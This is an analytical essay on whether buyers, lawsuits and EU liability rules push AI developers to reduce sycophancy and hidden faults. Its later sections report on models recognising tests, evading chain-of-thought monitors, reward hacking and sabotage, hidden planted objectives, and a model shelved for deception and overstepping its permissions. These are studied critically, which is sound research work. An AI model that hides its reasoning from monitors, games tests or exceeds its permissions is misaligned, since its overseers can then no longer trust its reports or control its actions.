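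Consumers still bring in billions, so neither company can ignore them. But business revenue comes from much larger accounts. Franzen reports that about 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million in a year. A developer would have to lose more than 41,000 subscribers paying $20 a month to lose as much revenue as it would from one such customer, and those subscribers are unlikely to leave together or to explain why.

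### What the products share

Business demand could improve consumer chatbots through a shared base model, shared safety training, a shared brand, and staff who use the same assistant at home and at work.

Training a leading model is so expensive that developers have a strong incentive to train one and sell it to everyone. Adjusting a finished model's tone costs far less, and writing a system prompt costs almost nothing. Improvements in a model's knowledge are therefore likely to reach consumers, but a developer can cheaply set the amount of flattery separately for each product.

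Anthropic says in its prospectus that the tools it sells to companies are "the same ones we use to build our own applications" (Rijo 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). In September 2026 the company began merging Claude.ai, its chat product, with Cowork, its agent for office work. A merged application makes it harder to tune models separately for companies and consumers, though neither fact establishes that both groups get identically tuned models.

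OpenAI has been more explicit about using different models. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model that answered most ChatGPT questions and a slower "thinking" model for harder ones. Developers who bought GPT-5 through the programming interface (API) got the thinking model, but could request the ChatGPT version under another name. Subscribers could also choose the thinking model, so which model people used depended partly on whether their use was casual or demanding.

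Both developers publish rules that apply across their products. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which covers ChatGPT and the API, tells models not to be sycophantic. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, covers its general-access models but not some specialised ones. These documents are good evidence of what the developers intend but weaker evidence of how each product behaves.

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps and notes that they do not apply to the API. This difference may have favoured consumers, because the prompt for Claude 4, released in May 2025, told the model never to open by calling a question good, great or fascinating. A company building its own chatbot on Claude had to add such an instruction itself if it wanted one.

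A developer that sells consumer and business products under one brand has reason to worry that a consumer scandal will scare off business customers. There is little sign so far that this has happened at OpenAI. Sacra, a research firm, estimates the company's first-quarter revenue at $5.7 billion, which puts business revenue at about $2.3 billion or a little more. Business revenue had roughly doubled by the third quarter, even though Florida and a bereaved family had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in the meantime. Companies may have been concerned but bought anyway because the coding tools were useful enough.

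Staff who use an assistant all day may learn where it goes wrong and be more cautious with chatbots at home. They also bring their preferences as consumers to work, so an employer that buys the chatbot its staff already like is following consumer choice. Dresser describes OpenAI's business growth as building on its strength with consumers.

### What consumers teach the models

Anthropic and OpenAI both train on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out. Anthropic's commercial terms bar it from training on business customers' content, and OpenAI does not train on such content by default. When consumers and businesses share a model, consumers' tastes can therefore influence the version that businesses buy.

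Users' tastes can push a chatbot toward flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that praised poor ideas and endorsed users' doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because trial users seemed to like it.

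A company that built its product on a date-stamped version of GPT-4o would not have received the update, because those versions stay fixed. Separate tuning protected businesses from a fault that consumer ratings had helped to create. Consumers also got the fault corrected within days, without a lawsuit, because the flattery was so blatant that users posted examples and laughed at them. Subtler flattery might have gone uncorrected for months.

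In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered less. Many users complained that they had lost a friend or that the new model was cold. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers within days and soon made GPT-5 warmer, and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy. That may well be right, but the study described by Bengio and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. In that study, training models to sound warmer also made them more likely to endorse false beliefs.

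Consumer and business products also differ in advertising. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements for American users of its free and cheapest plans, but kept them out of its business products. The company promises that advertisers cannot influence answers. Sacra estimates advertising revenue at $1 billion a year as of August, roughly 2% of OpenAI's total. That is too little to dominate product decisions, but it gives OpenAI a reason to keep free users talking. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic's prospectus contains no advertising business. Subscriptions weaken the link between revenue and attention but do not remove it, because people cancel products they no longer enjoy.

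A companion app has no business customers pushing it to be more reliable and honest. Its users pay for company, and a character that corrected their spelling and doubted their plans would be a worse product. Accuracy matters little for this purpose, and honesty may reduce revenue if it means reminding lonely users that they aren't talking to a person.

### Measuring the gap

The *GPT-5 System Card* comes fairly close to comparing a consumer model with a business one. On OpenAI's test for sycophancy, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast ChatGPT model 0.052 and the thinking model 0.040. On questions typical of ChatGPT use, OpenAI found at least one major factual error in 11.6% of the fast model's answers and 4.8% of the thinking model's.

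Both models flatter users much less than GPT-4o did, so most of that improvement reached casual users. The two models differ more in factual errors, but probably because the thinking model uses more computing time on each answer, not because OpenAI chose to give consumers something worse. OpenAI ran the tests itself, and it compared the models rather than the finished products, which have different instructions.

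A better test would ask a developer's free app, paid app, business workspace and API the same questions on the same day. Half the questions should include a user's mistaken belief, such as the wrong dose for a drug or confidence in a hopeless business plan, and the graders should not know which product gave each answer. Repeating the questions through the API with the consumer app's system prompt would help separate the effect of instructions from that of tuning. The test would need about 430 questions per product to distinguish a 10% error rate from a 5% one, and about 6,700 to distinguish 5% from 4%.

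One such test would measure the gap but wouldn't show who caused it. If researchers repeated it every month, they could see whether improvements appear first in business products and reach the free app later. That pattern would be much better evidence that business demand helps consumers than a small gap on a single day.

### What American consumers and states have sued over

Individual users have little bargaining power. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for American users capped its liability at $100 or a year's fees, whichever was greater, and required arbitration unless the user opted out. The most significant consumer lawsuits concern deaths and severe psychological harm, which are far more serious than a dispute like Moffatt's.

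In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI under the number JCCP 5431, which puts them before one judge but keeps them as separate claims. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that they also allege OpenAI rushed the product to market without adequately testing its "sycophantic design". National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) stresses that the cases are about sycophancy and have nothing to do with hallucinated facts.

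The coordination order does not prove any of this. As of May, the court still had to decide whether ChatGPT is a product, since strict product liability does not normally apply to services. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings. The company may also invoke the First Amendment, which protects speech, or Section 230, a law that shields websites from liability for what others post on them.

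The plaintiffs may also need to describe a feasible safer design, which is difficult when even developers cannot explain why a model produced particular words. But if OpenAI sold companies a version of the same model tuned to be less flattering, a lawyer could point to that version as the safer design.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the nearest precedent, though an early one. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son took his own life. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the app as a product where the harm came from its design, but not where it came from the ideas expressed in it. She declined at that stage to hold that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, and she let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component. *New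 Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that the parties announced a settlement in January 2026 on largely undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app had caused the death.

Third parties have sued as well. In May 2026 the family of Tiru Chabba, who died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. According to Rinkerman, the complaint mainly alleges that the chatbot went along with the gunman and that OpenAI had no adequate way to refer dangerous conversations to a person. It also lists false and fabricated answers among ChatGPT's hazards.

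State governments can sue without waiting for an injured user to find a lawyer. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Anthropic may face similar scrutiny. Franzen reports that the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from it in October on consumer protection and product safety, though the demand does not mean that Anthropic broke any law.

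### What changed in the products

OpenAI's and Character.AI's own announcements give the dates of the main changes.

| Date | Change | What had happened before |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws the flattering GPT-4o update | Users complained publicly |
| September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in August |
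| October 2025 | OpenAI retrains ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress | The same suit, and wide press coverage |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | Garcia sued in October 2024, and other families followed |
| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages on its consumer plans | More families sued in November 2025 |
| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT but keeps it in the API | OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day |

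The lawsuits probably hastened some of these changes. OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued, and released parental controls five weeks later. But journalists and politicians were also pressing the company, and its own doctors were advising it, so nobody outside can say what the suit alone achieved.

Most of the changes deal with children and crises. Age checks and parental controls do not help a healthy adult whose chatbot overpraises her business plan. The October retraining went further because it changed the model's behaviour, and OpenAI included emotional reliance on the chatbot as a target. But a developer that wants to avoid another wrongful-death suit can focus on the rare conversations that might lead to one, without reducing everyday flattery.

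Lawsuits may also influence what developers write down. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* predicts that plaintiffs will demand internal safety tests, and advises companies that a record of thorough testing will help them in court. A record of a known fault that the company didn't fix would hurt its case. The lawyers in Schwarcz and Wolff's account of cyber insurance sometimes preferred to have no such records.

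### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that the company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors. This does not show that the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy. The terms of the Garcia settlement are largely secret, and the company may have been hurt more by cutting teenagers off from its main feature a year earlier, or by the expense of running a chatbot for people who mostly pay nothing.

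In early December a buyer won the Character.AI platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million. The sale still needs the court's approval. In *Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI promises that the service will keep running and that users' data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Forty-two attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot.

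If the sale goes through, the investors will have lost most of their money, but the product will survive. Buyers in this kind of bankruptcy sale usually take the business free of most earlier claims, so the new owner may get a popular companion app with few of its old legal liabilities. Families with unpaid claims would have to share whatever is left with the other creditors. This is the judgment-proof problem in a consumer market, and it weakens the deterrent for future companion app start-ups.

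### The new European rules

The revised EU Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will give Europeans a clearer right to sue over harmful software because it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and each member state must write it into national law. An older product can come under the new rules if an update changes it substantially.

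Only individuals can claim, and they need not have bought or used the product. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her harm. She does not have to prove carelessness, and the firm cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability. A court can order the firm to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. These rules help most with tracing a harm to an AI system, where many claims would otherwise fail. A developer can also be liable for a model that another firm built into its app.

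The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover purely financial loss, damage to property used only for work, or loss of data used for work, even if the owner also uses the data privately.

| What the AI does | What the user loses | Can she claim under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a refund period | The price of a ticket | No |
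| Praises a hopeless business plan | Her savings | No |
| Deletes her family photographs | Personal data | Yes, if she proves a defect |
| Reinforces a delusion until she needs psychiatric care | Her health | Possibly, if she proves a defect and its effect |
| Gives the wrong dose of a medicine | Her health | Unclear |

Most false or flattering answers waste time or money, or do no measurable harm, so the directive does not cover them. A user may still have a claim under contract or consumer law, but without the advantages of strict liability.

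The wrong dose is a harder case because the directive's introductory text says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar question under the old directive. A column in the Austrian newspaper *Krone* had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

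A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is like the newspaper column. The user could reply that a newspaper doesn't tailor its advice to each reader, and that the defect is in the software rather than in one sentence it produced. The judge in *Garcia* made much the same distinction between an app's design and the ideas expressed in it. If European courts follow her, an injured user's lawyer would do better to challenge the model's general tendency to agree with people than any particular answer it gave the user.

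## How far the pressure reaches dispositions that buyers cannot see

A lawyer who challenges a model's general tendency has to prove that the tendency exists, and an outsider's only evidence is the model's observed behavior. Buyers have the same problem. They can reward or punish a model's answers, but a disposition also includes what the model would do in situations that have not come up yet.

Suppose an airline can choose between two chatbots. One is honest with every passenger, while the other is honest only when the airline is likely to check and otherwise steers passengers away from refunds. Both give the same answers to the airline's test questions. If the airline initially thought there was a 5% chance it had been sold the second chatbot, it should still think so after a thousand perfect answers, because either chatbot was certain to give them. Training has the same limitation, because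 a developer that rewards only answers it can check gives both models the same score and so doesn't favour the honest one.

A fault that never appears costs the airline nothing. But companies change how they use a model, and a fault that was harmless can then become expensive, for example when a chatbot that used to explain refunds starts issuing them. Tests can miss such a fault because it is rare, because it appears only in untested circumstances, or because the model detects a test and behaves better during it. More testing helps with rare faults, and more varied testing helps with untested circumstances, but neither helps much if the model can distinguish a test from real use.

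### What a clean record rules out

If the airline runs 3,000 independent trials and finds no failures, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate above about 0.1%, because a higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean record over *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures the bound allows in 10 million uses |
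|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. Whether 10,000 failures would matter depends on the job. If they are wrong answers about refunds and 1% lead to a $650 claim, they cost the airline $65,000. If they are unauthorised payments, the airline needs a far lower limit, which would take more trials than it could check by hand. The trials also have to be independent. Thirty questions, each reworded a hundred times, may provide little more evidence than thirty trials, and thirty trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

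Developers have started to advertise results of this kind. OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI tells customers they can delegate tasks with greater confidence because of this result, so it evidently expects them to pay for this sort of restraint. The improvement is large whatever the size of the test, but the number of trials limits how confident buyers can be that the true rate is near zero. Even if there were no cases in 100 trials, the true rate could still be 3%.

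The technical documentation is more careful than the advertising. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to state that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Circumstances the tests left out

The 0.1% bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose a chatbot gives correct refund advice on ordinary days but invents rules whenever a strike cancels hundreds of flights. The airline tests it on 3,000 conversations from a quiet month and finds no errors. If 1% of the next 10 million conversations take place during strikes, the chatbot fails 100,000 times, ten times as often as the bound allows. A random sample of 3,000 conversations from a year that included strikes would have contained about 30 of these failures, but no sample of past conversations can include situations the airline has never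 faced.

The same thing happens when a company tests a model in one format and uses it in another. Hubinger (2025) and co-authors at Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, taught a model about reward hacking, which means earning a high score through an unintended shortcut, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. They then trained it on real coding exercises. The model learned to take such shortcuts, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempted to sabotage software, including the code for the researchers' own paper. After standard safety training with chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A buyer who tried out this model in a chat window would have approved it, and would have found the fault only after giving it tools and tasks to carry out.

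### Models that recognise a test

*I think you’re testing me* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested. One of its replies to testers was, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." According to the news site Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research later found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at a high level of reasoning. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reported more such signs than before and, in some tests, a greater ability to evade monitors that read the model's reasoning.

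A model that recognises a test may still answer exactly as it would have otherwise. If it behaves better, the effect on the statistics depends on how often it recognises the test. Suppose a model recognises 41.1% of the airline's 3,000 trials and never fails in those. Only the other 1,767 trials show how it ordinarily behaves, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.17%, or 17,000 failures in 10 million uses. That increase is modest, but the calculation assumes the model mentions every test it recognises. If it recognises all of them and mentions only 41.1%, the trials provide no evidence of how it treats passengers.

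This also affects how to read the vending-machine simulations, in which GPT-6 Astra was the only model that never lied. It may have an honest disposition, or it may have behaved well partly because it could tell that the shop was simulated. Testers could learn more by comparing how it behaved when it mentioned a test and when it did not, though a difference might also arise because the more artificial scenarios were easier.

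Deployers have one advantage over developers, which is that they can test a model on their own customers' conversations. An airline has millions of these, and a replayed conversation contains fewer clues that it is a test than a scenario that a researcher invented. The airline can also check a random sample of live conversations, which are not tests at all. Live checks work for a chatbot that gives refund advice, but they work less well for an agent with access to the airline's bank account, because the agent could lose a lot of money before the airline discovers its disposition.

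### What it takes to find a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) studied whether auditors could find a disposition that researchers had trained into a language model. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. Reward models have biases, and the researchers trained the language model to pursue whatever those biases favoured, then trained it not to reveal this objective. In one example from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the model recommended bottled water too often.

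Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model. Three could examine its internal workings and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a review from Google DeepMind, concludes that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data. That is likely, but four teams are very few. Even if access had made no difference, there would have been a one in four chance that the only team to fail was the one with the least access.

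Later researchers replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can repeat an investigation many times without remembering the answer from earlier attempts. Anthropic gave its agent the same model that the human auditors had investigated. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it would not readily admit to. Their agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation counted as successful if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

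| Auditor | Access | How often it found the planted fault |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams | Prompts, internal workings, training data | 3 of 3 |
| One human team | Prompts only | 0 of 1 |
| Anthropic's agent, one investigation | Prompts, internal workings, training data | 13% |
| Anthropic's agent, many investigations pooled | The same | 42% |
| AuditBench agent | Prompts only | 35.5% |
| AuditBench agent with its best extra tool | Prompts, and text without the chat format | 58.0% |

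The AuditBench rows involve different faults from the other rows, so the table does not show that an agent with only prompts outperforms one with full access. Anthropic's 13% result shows that full access is not enough. Anthropic's agent tended to fixate on early ideas, and pooling many investigations helped because they started in different directions. The tools for examining internal activity and searching the training data were both key to the agent's successes.

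An airline that buys a model through a programming interface is in much the same position as the team that failed. In some ways it is worse off, because the team's members were specialists whose whole job was to find something wrong. The airline also probably can't use the best AuditBench tool, in which a second model writes varied openings and the target continues them as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. Commercial chat services generally impose that format. The 35.5% is therefore the closest figure to what a determined customer could achieve, and few customers would try that hard.

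Some planted faults were much easier to find than others. Flattery shows up in ordinary answers, so the AuditBench agent reliably found it with prompts alone. Deferring to users who are wrong is closer to what makes sycophancy harmful, but the agent found this tendency in only 17 of 64 investigations. Giving the agent summaries of long test conversations raised this to 41. Other models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by prompting, and an airline's staff would have no reason to pose as Anthropic researchers.

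Better tools have improved detection unevenly. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a model with a reference version to see what training changed. One of its methods greatly improved detection of faults that models had learned from written descriptions, but barely helped with faults learned from example conversations. These results may understate what auditors can now do, since the AuditBench agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. They may also overstate it because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, deliberate, narrow training can leave traces that make a fault easier to find than one that emerges by itself.

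### How a penalty can hide a fault

When customers complain, a developer can train the model to stop doing whatever they complained about. But training rewards or penalizes only what the scorer can observe. For example, a coding model might earn 1 point for passing the tests on a hard task. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, so it earns 0.4 points on average, while a shortcut always passes. A monitor reads the model's written reasoning and deducts 0.8 points whenever it detects a shortcut there.

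| What the model does | Average score without the monitor | Average score with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the task honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0.2 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |

Training strengthens whatever behavior scores best. With the penalty, an honest attempt scores higher than an open shortcut, but a silent shortcut scores highest. Honest attempts score highest only if the monitor also catches more than 75% of silent shortcuts. A heavier penalty would lower that threshold, but it would also punish the model more severely whenever the monitor raises a false alarm.

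Google produced a real example when it mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run, as Dragan and Popa describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

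If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and those the model did not mention rose from 112 to about 459. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement. The run was small and did not contribute to any product, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger runs. But in a comparable Google run where the scorer no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

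*CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper on reading a model's chain of thought, found that light training pressure from such a monitor made agents more capable and better behaved. Under heavier pressure, they learned to keep their intentions out of the reasoning while continuing to cheat. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained the AuditBench models not to confess to the behaviours planted in them. Confessions became much rarer, but here too the behaviours remained. Auditors succeeded only 22.2% of the time on average with models that had learned their faults from example conversations and then received the harsher version of this training.

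A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can also miss misrepresentation. *Why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, found that when models misrepresent their work, their reasoning often contains no plan to deceive, only a remark that it is time to summarise what they did. Developers can monitor actions instead, and Forkast reports that this works better on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. But for the earlier models in *CoT Monitoring*, reading the reasoning was far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

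A vendor that trains its chatbot on customer complaints creates the same incentive, even if it has no intention of deceiving anyone.

### When visible honesty spreads

The same research suggests that pressure on visible faults may also reduce hidden ones. *Why do models task game* reports that, across many models, those that cheat more as agents also tend to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that does not exist. If one underlying tendency produces both faults, a buyer who rejects models that invent answers also rejects models that cheat out of sight. The post calls this weak evidence and suggests another explanation, that some developers care more about both problems.

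Dispositions can spread from small matters to large ones. In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, training a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did minor harm raised its rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm from 28% to 78%. Training it to cheat only on tasks without oversight raised its rate of cheating on tasks where it had to evade oversight from 23% to 50%. All the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably made it easier for the habit to spread.

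These experiments did not test whether the reverse also holds, so that a model trained to be honest about refund periods would also be honest when nobody checks. The chat-trained model that still misbehaved as an agent is a counterexample. Much may depend on how a developer removes the visible fault. A filter like the one on the Hamm clinic's chatbot affects only one word, whereas changing how the model deals with uncertainty could affect its conduct everywhere.

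*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 6 December 2026) covers a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This could be because the developers reduced the underlying tendency to cheat or because the models became better at recognising tests, and customers benefit either way. Since the models may be recognising tests, the result is most convincing for tasks that look like ordinary work.

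### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer has training data, staff and access to the model's internal workings that a buyer lacks, so it could reject a model for a fault no customer would find. OpenAI did something close to this in September 2026. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

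Customers may have influenced OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra even though they never saw the model. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI expected it to be much better at working without human help. A business that gives an agent broad access to its software will often notice when the agent opens an application it was not permitted to use. OpenAI had also been advertising GPT-6 Astra's restraint for less than a month, and a successor that overstepped would have undermined that claim. On this view, OpenAI anticipated what buyers would punish, as a company under selection pressure should. This explains the concern about overstepping better than the concern about deception, since a customer may never discover a successful lie.

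Liability is a weaker explanation. OpenAI's terms make users responsible for what agents do on their behalf, and the main lawsuits against the company were about vulnerable people who talked to ChatGPT. Strangers whose systems an agent damaged could still sue, and the company's lawyers may well have pointed this out.

Jain herself attributed this to company policy, saying that OpenAI wants development to be safe both inside the company and when it ships a model to users. OpenAI uses its own models, so an agent that deceives people would deceive its engineers before it reached any customer. A developer that uses its own models suffers some of the harm from a hidden fault and has the means to look for it, so it has a reason to be careful even without an observant buyer or a lawsuit.

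Politics may have mattered too. The Israeli journalist גינזבורג (2026) reports in *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור* that President Trump summoned the heads of the AI industry to sign a joint safety agreement two days before Google presented Gemini 4 Argon. That puts the meeting within about a day of OpenAI's announcement, though the timing could be a coincidence.

Public evidence doesn't show which of these motives drove OpenAI's decision. The decision was also a fairly small sacrifice, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two smaller models the week before, so it had current products to sell. A developer would give stronger evidence of a commitment to honesty by shelving a model while a rival was winning its customers, or by rejecting one for a fault that only an internal audit could reveal. Still, OpenAI gave up a planned release because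 of what it found in its own tests, which is evidence against the theory that developers respond only to complaints.

What a developer does after a failed audit matters as much as the audit. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of every 100 candidate models have a deceptive disposition and that audits catch 12 of them. If the developer discards those 12, then 8 of the remaining 88 models are deceptive, or 9%. If it instead retrains the 12 until they pass, and half of them only learn to hide the fault, 14 of the 100 are deceptive. Discarding a model is expensive, so developers are strongly tempted to retrain. The greater evaluation awareness of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, makes its good test results harder to interpret. It doesn't prove that OpenAI's training hid a fault, because more capable models may just be better at recognising tests.

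### Passing the information to buyers and insurers

Contracts could give buyers the access that the successful auditing teams had. The audit right in ThoughtRiver's proposed compromise requires evidence of a breach, so it would rarely help buyers find a fault that is still hidden. Most deployers couldn't use the access anyway. An airline that received a model's training data would need a research team to search it, and if a thousand airlines did this, each would pay for the same search.

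It makes more sense for one outside evaluator to investigate a model and publish the results for every buyer. This already happens to some extent. Apollo's work on evaluation awareness is one example. Forkast reports another, in which the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra could attack software supply chains in simulated environments. Google's report on Argon also has sections on independent testing of several dangerous capabilities. But developers decide how much access to grant and when to publish. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, despite earlier promises to the US government and at an international summit.

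A statement that a model passed an outside evaluation is of little use to a buyer without more detail. The number of independent trials determines the bound on the model's failure rate. How far a buyer can trust that bound depends on the share of tests the model recognised as tests and how it behaved in the rest. Buyers also need to know whether the developer wrote the tests before or after training, since the model may have practised on any written before. OpenAI added some information about this timing when it amended the GPT-6 Astra system card.

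Incident reports describe real use, so they avoid the problem of evaluation awareness. They can also reveal rare faults if someone collects them. Suppose 1,000 companies each have 10,000 conversations a year with the same model, and it fails seriously once in 100,000 conversations. About nine in ten of the companies will see no failure at all. An insurer that covers all of them could learn of around 100 failures, provided that the companies notice and report them. It could then charge more to cover that model or require a safeguard. Insurers have good reason to want this information, because the losses they fear most are those that come from a fault shared by every customer.

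Incidents can also improve later tests. OpenAI based its test for overstepping on an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and within weeks was quoting the result to customers. The test covers the circumstances of that incident and similar ones. But a fault that occurs only in different circumstances will not appear in any incident report until those circumstances arise.

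All these channels depend on developers not losing business for being candid. A developer that measures evaluation awareness and publishes a figure of 41.1% looks worse to a careless buyer than a rival that never measured it. If buyers respond by choosing the rival, developers learn to stop mentioning the problem, an effect like that of the misplaced penalty in Google's training run. A law that required every developer to publish the same measurements would prevent this. A large buyer can partly prevent it alone by asking every vendor for the figure and treating a missing figure as worse than a bad one.
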